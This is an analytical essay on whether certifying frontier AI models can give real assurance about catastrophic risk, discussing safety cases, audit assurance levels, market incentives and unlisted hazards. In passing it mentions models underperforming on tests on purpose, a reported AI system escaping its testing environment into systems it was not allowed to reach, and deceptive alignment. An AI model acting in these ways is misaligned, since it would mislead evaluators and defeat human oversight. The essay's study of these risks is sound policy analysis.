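# Whether certification can provide meaningful assurance about advanced AI risks

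## What a certificate claims and what would make it meaningful

In certification, an independent body examines a product or organisation and formally states that it meets requirements set beforehand. Aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, test laboratories certify electrical appliances, and most people rely on these certificates every day without reading them. Researchers, companies and legislators now ask whether certification could also work for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They are concerned with catastrophic harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a system that escapes its developer's control. The case for certification depends on whether a certificate can give people good reason to believe that a particular model will not cause such harm.

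These systems are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, because capabilities bear more directly on risk than spending or computing power does. Lawmakers often define them by the amount of computation used in training instead. The main US bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose independent evaluation and reporting requirements on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

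As of late 2026 no government certifies frontier models as safe, although outside assessment is growing. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In September OpenAI backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment for the first time (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But the White House accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump the same month is voluntary, and in December AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before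 they release a model (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Her plan is an outline, and a federal agency would first have to write the standards.

### Six kinds of statement about one model

Suppose a company has just trained a model, and people worry that it could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. That worry could prompt at least six kinds of statement, which are easy to confuse.

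An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give one group of novices the model and another group a search engine, set both the same planning exercise, and find that the group with the model scored eleven points higher. This measures the difference between the groups, but testing cannot determine whether eleven points is too many.

The company can answer that question alone by declaring that the model falls below the danger threshold in its own safety policy. The declaration may well be right, since nobody knows the model better than the company does. But the company's staff picked the threshold and ran the test with a launch date in mind, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

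A safety case requires more from the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The developer usually writes it and somebody else reviews it, presuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. For the model in the example, the developer might argue that a catastrophe would require the model to cross one of several capability lines, that experts drew those lines for stated reasons, that the tests show the model crosses none of them, and that the risk is therefore below an agreed level. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues set that level at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The author of a safety case has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, which a checklist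 of good practices would not require. Critics reply that the format gives false comfort, because an adequate safety case is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners in other industries mostly think they do.

An audit is an independent examination of claims, systems or practices against criteria. An auditor of the bioweapons tests would read the logs, check that the testers had the model the company plans to release, interview the people who ran the trial and test the safeguards. Part of this work is verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may end in a list of findings and recommendations with no overall verdict.

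A certificate commits the certifier to the judgment that a model meets a particular requirement. The certifier bases this judgment on test results, the developer's argument and any audit findings. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA (2024) accordingly treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification.

A voluntary certificate may win its holder customers, but it gives no new permission. A licence does give permission, and NTIA observes that certification becomes licensing if the state forbids release without a certificate. If a public authority must itself judge the required tests before anyone may release the product, the regime is called approval regulation.

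Readers of any of these documents want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has examined. By this definition, a company's own declaration provides no assurance, however honest it is. Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose grading it in four AI Assurance Levels.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate need not be about a model. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Certification Working Group, 2024), a paper by academics, auditors and companies, allows for certificates about organisations, their personnel, their systems or their products. A complete certificate has six parts, whatever it is about. The entries below are from an invented certificate for the model in the example.

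| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Version 3.1 of the model, with its filters on, as the company offers it to paying customers |
| Requirements | The model gives a novice no substantial help, beyond what a search engine gives, with any pathogen on a list of forty |
| Evidence | A controlled trial with 200 novices, two months of adversarial testing by specialists, and the company's own test logs |
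| Certifier | A laboratory that a national accreditation body has approved for this work |
| Conditions of validity | Twelve months, or until the company retrains the model, weakens a filter or adds a new tool |
| Consequence of refusal | The company may not offer the model to the public |

Of these entries, the choice of requirement matters most. The one in the table concerns an outcome. The laboratory could much more easily have attested that the company tests all its models by a recognised method, or that the design includes an approved filter, and many buyers would not notice the difference. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes because a developer can follow every procedure and still end up with a dangerous system. The Certification Working Group found that early AI management standards instead concentrate on how organisations make and carry out decisions, and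 leave open whether the aim is safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. It wants governments to settle the aim, because otherwise certifiers do not know what to look for and purchasers cannot compare certificates.

Buyers can misread a certificate as covering more than the object it assesses. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole from one of its parts. A buyer makes this error by treating a certificate for version 3.1 as an assessment of the company's security, or of the unfiltered copy that its engineers use.

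Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might write the conditions of validity. They include a margin for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training on the order of a tenth of the original computation. Once these changes use up the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

The laboratory's full claim is narrow. It says only that this version met this requirement in this setting, on this evidence, and it holds until one of the listed things changes. A newspaper would shorten that to "certified safe". Financial auditors have long had the same problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap, meaning the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor had a mandate to check.

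### When a certificate justifies trust

How much assurance a certificate provides depends on how much less likely the certifier would have been to issue it if the model had been dangerous. Even a true certificate can provide almost no assurance if a dangerous model would have been about as likely to receive it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and a certifier passes 95 per cent of the safe models and 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. Of all models, 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent are then safe and certified, and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent are dangerous and certified. The chance that a certified model is dangerous is about 0.6 per cent, down from 10 per cent before certification. If the certifier instead passes 90 per cent of the dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 9.5 per cent. A buyer then learns almost nothing from a certificate, even though more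 than nine in ten go to safe models and the certifier will rarely be seen to be wrong.

The share of dangerous models that pass certification stays low only if four conditions hold. The requirements have to cover the hazards that matter, the evidence has to show that the model meets them, the model in use has to be the one the certifier assessed, and the certifier has to be competent and free to refuse. To reduce harm, the certificate must also change what the developer does. The invented certificate can fail on any of these points even if every statement in it is true.

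A certificate's requirement may not cover the main danger. If it lists forty pathogens, for example, the danger may lie in one that isn't listed, or in the model's skill at breaking into hospital networks. The model would then meet the requirement, but a far more dangerous model would meet it just as easily.

Or suppose the evidence was thin because the specialists had two days instead of two months and could only type questions into the public interface. Even if the model is harmless, the testers would have seen much the same answers from one that gives dangerous help only to a patient and inventive user, so the laboratory would be right by luck. Brundage and colleagues say that most current third-party evaluations have this kind of access, with no view of the model's internal workings.

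A certificate can also become outdated when the company updates its system. The laboratory certifies version 3.1 in March, and in May the company releases version 3.2 with a new research tool. The March certificate is still accurate, but it covers a version that customers no longer use, and more testing of that version would not help them.

A certifier's staff may lack the skill to recognise a dangerous answer, or they may know that a refusal would send the company and its fee to a rival certifier. If they pass every applicant, a certificate doesn't help the reader tell a safe model from the others, even when the safe model deserves it. Accreditation, in which another body vets the certifier, is the usual remedy for incompetence, but it probably does less for independence. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any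 outside assessment that draws on non-public information.

A certificate can meet all the other conditions and still prevent no harm if it doesn't change the developer's conduct. A company might release a model after the laboratory refuses to certify it, or apply only for models it expects to pass and release the rest without certificates. Every certificate issued would then be true and well founded, but the public would face the same danger as before. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, makes this objection to third-party testing in general. She told an interviewer in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). For a certificate, such tools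 might include a legal ban on releasing uncertified models, or large customers who refuse to buy them.

### What is unusual about frontier models

These conditions apply to certificates for boilers as much as for AI. Frontier models make several of them harder to meet at the same time.

Frontier models are general-purpose. A medical device has an intended use, and international guidance on product safety has readers start by identifying that use, who the users will be and what could go wrong. People can use a frontier model for nearly any purpose, so a certifier cannot derive its hazards from its intended use. Existing standards offer limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that standards bodies developed most AI risk-management standards for narrow systems, before frontier models existed, and that the field has changed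 too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. Anyone writing requirements today must therefore do so without that consensus.

Developers also choose a model's data, amount of computation and training method, but they learn what it can do mostly by testing it afterwards. An engineer, by contrast, chooses the load that a bridge will carry. Brundage and colleagues argue that the most capable models are the least well understood simply because they are new, and they expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically. If a model does so in a test for bioweapons knowledge, the certifier will see a reassuringly low score even though the model knows more than it showed.

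Companies also keep changing the model, the software around it and the tools it can reach, and users find new ways to work with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them fails. By that measure, the invented certificate's twelve-month term looks long, even with its list of events that end it early.

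A frontier model can do harm before its developer releases it. Employees may use it internally, thieves may steal it, or it may act beyond the bounds of a test. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems that were off limits to it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A certifier who started work only when the model was ready for customers would have been too late for that incident. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells.

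## The case for certification: accountability and a market for assurance

Supporters of certification make two arguments. The accountability argument is that a certificate ties named people to a specific claim, which gives them a reason to make sure it is true. The economic argument is that a credible certificate lets developers profit from being careful, so more of them will be. This works well for many ordinary products, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk because the people who buy AI models would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe.

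### Why care goes unpaid

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. That price is too low for people with good cars, so they keep them, and the cars left for sale are worse than average.

The same thing could happen to developers who sell a coding assistant. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of them test thoroughly and pay for strong safeguards, while the other half are careless. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay $100 a year per user for a careful developer's assistant and $60 for a careless one's. The careful developer's assistant costs $85 to supply and the careless one's costs $50. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = $80. A careful developer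 loses $5 per user at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Buyers then realise that only careless developers remain, and the price falls to $60. Careless developers make a $10 profit per user, and nobody sells the better assistant, although buyers value it at $15 more than it costs. Careful developers can cover their costs only if buyers believe that at least five developers in eight are careful.

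Brundage and colleagues expect something similar among frontier AI developers, with responsible ones spending more on safety while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of quality that buyers of AI can't check for themselves. Credence attributes, such as whether a system treats people fairly, show up only over many observations. One customer will struggle to assess them, but a certifier can collect enough cases to do so. Outsiders can't detect Potemkin attributes, such as how extensively the developer tested the system before release, however long they watch, so only someone with inside information can report on them.

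### How a certificate could separate developers

Michael Spence's work on signalling, which began in 1973 with the job market, gives the condition under which a credential solves Akerlof's problem. The credential has to be harder or more expensive to get for people who lack the quality than for people who have it, and the difference has to be large enough that people who lack the quality don't seek the credential.

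In the coding example, a certificate that buyers trust raises the price from $60 to $100. Suppose each attempt to get one costs $3 per user, and careful developers pass first time. They make $100 − $85 − $3 = $12 per user, more than the $10 they could make by cutting corners. A careless developer can keep reapplying. If it passes one attempt in twenty, it needs twenty attempts on average, which cost $60 per user and raise its price by only $40, so it won't apply. If it passes one attempt in three, the average cost is $9 and it will apply. The break-even pass rate is 7.5 per cent. If all the careless developers get certified, the price of a certified assistant falls back to $80, and a careful developer loses $8 per user instead of $5.

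The chance of refusal therefore separates the developers, and the fee by itself does very little. This matters for frontier AI because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford almost any certifier's fee. Cihon and colleagues similarly advise that assessments should not be onerous, because good applicants would stay away, but that failing one should seriously damage a company's reputation or sales. They add that customers may first have to learn to penalise companies that fail.

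There is some evidence that certificates can work like this. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and companies that already cared about the environment may have been more likely to apply.

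A certification programme can fail by certifying things that don't meet its criteria, which Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling. It can also fail because its criteria don't serve its purpose even when everyone meets them (means-ends decoupling). Researchers could look for means-ends decoupling in ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because pollution can be measured every year, but they could not do the same for catastrophes that have never happened.

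### Who bears the harm

Buyers are even worse at judging catastrophic risk than ordinary quality. A million uneventful conversations with a model reveal little about what it would do for a skilled attacker. Akerlof's seller knows that his car is a lemon, but an AI developer may not know whether its model could help someone start an epidemic, and a certificate can't convey information that nobody has. The developer does know how thoroughly it checked and what it found, and this is the information a certifier can most readily give outsiders.

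The bigger difficulty is that buyers may not pay for the information. Suppose a model adds one chance in 10,000 per year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, or a little over a cent for each of eight billion people. For a company with 10,000 employees, their combined share is about $125 a year. The company would avoid almost none of that by choosing another supplier, since the model would still be on the market. So it might pay a good deal for a certificate about data leaks and almost nothing for one about pandemics. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale an externality. The few customers planning an attack would prefer the model with the weakest safeguards.

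Brundage and colleagues accept that markets alone may not be enough. They say some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't focus on business customers or on releasing products at all, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

A possible reply is that developers would suffer from each other's disasters. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, thousands of babies went to hospital, and Brundage and colleagues report that distrust of Chinese milk lasted at least a decade. They also mention the Three Mile Island accident as a setback for nuclear power in general. AI developers as a group might therefore want certification even if their customers are indifferent. But each developer still has an interest in letting the others pay for it. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some take part, the responsible developers will be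 at a disadvantage and the public will remain exposed to the rest.

Malta's experience suggests that voluntary demand for certification can be weak. Its government launched a certificate for AI systems in the summer of 2020 and expected public agencies, businesses and consumers to ask for it. Cihon and colleagues reported in May 2021 that nobody had applied. This was a new scheme in a small country, long before today's models. But the Certification Working Group still found little sign of demand in 2024, and warned that certifiers will not invest in tools and training until they can expect a return.

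### Where demand could come from

Insurers are a likely source of demand for assurance, because they pay for accidents and so have a reason to ask how likely accidents are. Brundage and colleagues hope that premiums would give the public an ongoing measure of AI risk. They compare AI with cyber insurance, which struggled until standard security assessments supplied enough data. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 million or $1 trillion. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms altogether. Brundage and colleagues also think that insurance fits the operational risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

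Governments could also create demand for certification by refusing to buy uncertified models for hospitals or the armed forces. Unlike a private buyer, a government has some responsibility for the wider public, so it has more reason to pay for protection against catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, though they note that not every frontier developer sells to government.

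A law could require certification from a developer that has no customers and no insurance. Cihon and colleagues report that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, although researchers have sometimes found voluntary ones more cost-effective. In September Franziska Weindauer, who heads the AI laboratory of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, called for compulsory independent testing of new chatbots before release, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). Testing organisations would gain business from compulsory testing, but the calculation of who bears the harm also supports it.

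If a law creates the demand for certification, the economic argument changes. Developers no longer seek certificates to win customers, and the main reader of a certificate is a regulator.

### Someone to hold to account

The accountability argument doesn't depend on what buyers will pay. Nobody can disprove a company's announcement that it takes safety seriously. But if an executive and a laboratory both sign a statement that version 3.1 of its model gives novices no substantial help with forty listed pathogens, anyone who later sees the test logs can check the statement and ask who signed it and what they knew.

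*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes a similar "trust but verify" view. It calls for developers to publish more about their systems and for independent parties to verify safety claims. It also calls for whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release, which would help expose false claims that verifiers missed.

Existing schemes show how to create such a record. Under the EU's CE marking, many manufacturers may declare for themselves that a product meets the rules, but they must keep detailed technical documentation and accept legal responsibility if the product later proves unsafe. Malta required each applicant to name a responsible administrator. In most cases, the applicant also had to build in a component that logged the system's activity and was kept in Malta, within reach of the authorities.

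A signature may matter most before anything goes wrong. An executive who has to sign a statement for the auditors has a reason to ask the safety team whether it is true, and a worried engineer has a specific sentence to object to. This seems plausible, but the research that Brundage and colleagues cite shows only that auditing makes an organisation's claims more credible to others, not that it makes the people inside more careful. Good records can also protect a company, for example by showing that it followed best practice and that a user was to blame.

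Signatories can protect themselves in less useful ways, most easily by making the claim so narrow that it could hardly be false. The developer can also blame the certifier, who then points out that the problem was outside the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues worry that accountability is diluted when several firms share an audit, and at their second level of assurance they want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit.

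Timing is a more serious problem. After a large enough catastrophe, knowing who signed would help little, and no company could pay for the damage. Accountability for catastrophic risk therefore has to work through smaller failures, such as a false statement found at the next audit or a near miss that somebody investigates. People must also still be able to act on what they learn. Cihon and colleagues doubt that certification would suit AI that reaches or exceeds human-level intelligence in many domains, because humans might be powerless to take corrective action. They suggest that certification of such AI might help only during development, while humans are still in control.

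### How much confidence an audit supports

People who sign or rely on a certificate need to know how strongly the evidence supports it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could in principle have high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. The paper gives sample conclusions for each level.

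| Level | Time and access | Sample conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
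| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
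| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. They still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

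AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They draw on arms control for AAL-4, which they envisage being used, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

When the paper was written, only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment started soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Those companies could be identified as the ones that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in more auditing because they work for firms that test or insure AI, including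 UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

The two recommended levels are a reasonable place to start, but both depend on the company being honest. An AAL-2 certificate could expose sloppy testing or selective reporting. It would be much weaker against a developer that hid a dangerous model, the kind of developer the public would most need protection from.

### What companies can buy today

Companies can already buy several kinds of assurance for AI products. Most of it concerns harms that customers would notice and pay to avoid, as the economic argument predicts.

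Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI, the British standards body, announced on 14 October 2026. The biometric scheme assesses high-risk systems, such as those that recognise people at a distance, against the EU AI Act. It is a pilot because the EU has not yet designated BSI to issue the formal certificates. The language-model scheme tests finished applications such as chatbots. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language, but Biometric Update lists no measure of whether the applications help users with weapons or hacking.

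BSI's risk-management scheme comes closest to addressing frontier risk. BSI assesses how well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of a particular product or model, and gives successful applicants a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". A frontier developer could presumably apply, but the certificate would cover how it manages risk, not how much danger remains.

Germany's TÜV organisations will offer a joint AI certification programme from 2027, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-advice service. TÜV assesses a system in a particular use, which suits a police force choosing software but doesn't cover other uses of the underlying model. In TÜV's own survey, 73 per cent of respondents said voluntary certificates from independent bodies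 were important. Asked whom they would most trust to test AI safety reliably, 55 per cent chose independent testers and 6 per cent chose manufacturers. BSI cites a similar poll of business leaders. Both organisations sell certificates, and calling certificates important in a survey doesn't show that someone would pay for one.

These schemes are hard to compare because they assess different things. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), which gives international guidance on designing them, is still a draft and open for public comment until 3 November.

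The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links its certificate to insurance. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks (Fortune, 2025). According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the vendor Fin, AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society, and AIUC updates it every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends the standard mainly to organisations that use agents at scale, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

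ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The policy covers financial losses from false answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive. Insurers can price these business losses, which are very different from an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that even for agents, the certificate's value will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

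Insurance for AI agents could still create some demand for audits of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues point to AIUC's standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Businesses would then have a reason to press their model suppliers for audits, but probably only of the risks their own policies cover.

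## Listed requirements and hazards nobody listed

A certificate lists the requirements the certifier has checked. Most certificates rest on enumerated requirements, which name in advance the hazards, design features or tests that an applicant must address. For example, the enumerated requirement "no substantial help with any of these forty pathogens" doesn't cover sabotage of water treatment plants.

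### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive rule specifies what the developer must do, such as removing papers on the forty pathogens from the training data. A certifier can check this by searching the data. But even if the developer has followed the rule, the model may learn much the same things from papers on related organisms.

A performance rule sets a limit and lets the developer choose how to meet it. For example, it might require that novices with the model score at most five points more than novices with a search engine. The one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is also a performance rule, though no trial could measure a risk that small.

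A goal-based rule requires the developer to persuade a reviewer that the system is safe enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains such a rule. Independent assessors would judge whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. The bill's definition doesn't set a number for either the risk or the benefits.

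Goal-based rules spread because prescriptive ones had proved inadequate. Buhl and colleagues explain that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave manufacturers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

Under a goal-based rule, the developer has to list the hazards in its safety argument, instead of the regulator listing them in the rule. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the usual order of work in safety engineering. Engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the risk from the others, record the remaining risk and who accepted it, and then build the safety argument on that record. Having the developer keep the list is an improvement, because the developer knows the system better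 and can add to the list within a day, but the list can still omit hazards that nobody has thought of.

### The argument from unlisted hazards

The objection to certifying frontier models against a list has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A certificate supports confidence only about the hazards its requirements cover.
2. Nobody can list all the serious hazards of a general-purpose model in advance.
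3. So a certified model may be dangerous in a way its certificate doesn't cover.

The claim about coverage is almost true by definition, but it has an exception. If a model is too weak to plan a simple laboratory experiment, it is probably too weak to do many other dangerous things, including some that nobody has listed. A model's failure on one test can therefore be reassuring about many dangers the test doesn't cover. Such evidence becomes less useful as models improve and no longer fail at most difficult tasks.

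The claim that nobody can write the full list combines two problems, one of which is that experts disagree about what belongs on it. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. They quote an earlier framework that defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues use tens of thousands of deaths as an example, while the bill sets its threshold at a little over fifty deaths. Feakins and colleagues add that a model that flatters users could cause psychological harm without any catastrophe. A legislature could settle these disagreements by choosing a definition.

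The other problem is that people writing requirements may fail to imagine a hazard, and a vote cannot fix that. For a kettle, an engineer can consider how the heat, electricity and water might each hurt someone. A frontier model has no single intended use, so engineers have no similar place to start.

A certified kettle may also be dangerous in some way nobody listed, so that possibility alone is not a reason to worry. The concern depends on how much of the total risk lies outside the list. Nobody has a good estimate of that for frontier models, so the argument can't show that certification is worthless. But a certifier who wants to call a model safe overall has to give some reason to think the unlisted share is small.

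### What defenders of lists can reply

The simplest reply is that certifying against a partial list still reduces known dangers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70 per cent of a model's catastrophic risk comes from listed hazards and 30 per cent from unlisted ones, and that certification removes nine-tenths of the listed risk. This would leave 7 + 30 = 37 per cent of the original risk. It would be foolish to give up such a large improvement because the list is incomplete.

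By the same figures, however, even a perfect certifier could not get the risk below 30 per cent of the original. Hazards that nobody checked now account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk (30 ÷ 37). The whole gain would disappear if hospitals and ministries took the certificate to cover every hazard and therefore used the model so much more widely that all its risks grew by a factor of 2.7.

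Lists of requirements can also grow. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would have to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year, and a regulator can write a requirement for a single design, as aviation authorities do. Aviation's rulebook is long partly because investigators have added to it after accidents. Revision could work well for hazards that give warning through near misses, provided that developers report the near misses and legislators act on them quickly. But society has to survive the first accident of each kind to learn from it, so revision can't be relied on for a hazard that first appears as a catastrophe.

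A better reply is that a requirement can name a few outcomes instead of listing every cause. "The model must not contribute to an event that kills more than fifty people" covers pathogens, water treatment plants and methods that nobody has imagined. This solves the problem of wording but not the problem of evidence. A certifier who signs that sentence needs grounds for thinking that none of the possible causes will occur, including the ones it can't name. The certifier knows what to test when the requirement lists forty pathogens, but it can support much less of the broad requirement.

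### How the car industry deals with unknown hazards

Car makers faced this problem with automated driving. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though every part works as its designers intended, for example because a camera mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. It divides driving scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). Unknown scenarios are those that nobody has thought of yet.

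If engineers know that low sun blinds the camera, the scenario is in area 2. They can add a radar or stop the car from driving itself at sunset, then test whether the remaining risk meets a limit they chose beforehand. They can only search for area 3 scenarios, by driving long distances on varied roads, simulating odd combinations of weather and traffic, and studying whatever surprises them. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. The manufacturer doesn't have to claim that area 3 is empty, only that the search was broad enough, and surprises rare enough by the end, for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

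A frontier developer could keep the same kind of record, and a certifier could examine it. If outside testers found a new kind of dangerous behaviour in each of the last four weeks, the search plainly isn't finished. A long period without new findings is harder to interpret than it would be for a car, because people who attack a model deliberately look for whatever the testers missed, while hazards such as fog occur regardless of the car's weaknesses. A car maker can also restrict its system to motorways in daylight, whereas Buhl and colleagues expect that a safety case for a frontier model will often cover open-ended use by many people.

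UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a pass mark for road tests. It also lists many topics, including maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, that the developer must address or, in many cases, may leave out with an explanation. These lists are reminders, and developers are still responsible for considering hazards that aren't on them.

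The standard also calls for developers to keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road. A developer of the invented model might assume that its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If weekly samples of conversations showed the filters missing 3 per cent, the safety case would need repair even though nobody had been hurt. Such checks can reveal an unlisted hazard before it causes a disaster, as long as the hazard affects something the developer measures.

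### What AI safety cases leave out

AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from these older industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they have left out much of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly propose to write one when the model is finished, to argue that tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument.

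Feakins and colleagues also have more specific complaints. One published template rests the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Another paper suggests turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, which would bring back the rigidity that safety cases were meant to avoid. Feakins and colleagues conclude that AI developers who don't adopt the methods of aviation and nuclear power can't cite those industries' use of safety cases as a reason to trust AI safety cases.

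This criticism is persuasive for hazards that someone has identified. A developer worried about pathogens can filter the training data, but only if it recognizes the risk before training begins. Starting early helps less with unlisted hazards, because a developer can't filter data for a danger it hasn't thought of. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

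Their worked example has the same gap. It supports the claim that a system will not lead to catastrophe by addressing a list of hazardous events. The list consists of output relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims), and "etc". The diagram includes a place for confidence that the list is complete. The example is only an illustration, but a real safety case would need to justify that confidence, and there is no established way to do so for a general-purpose model.

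### Testing a definition of catastrophe

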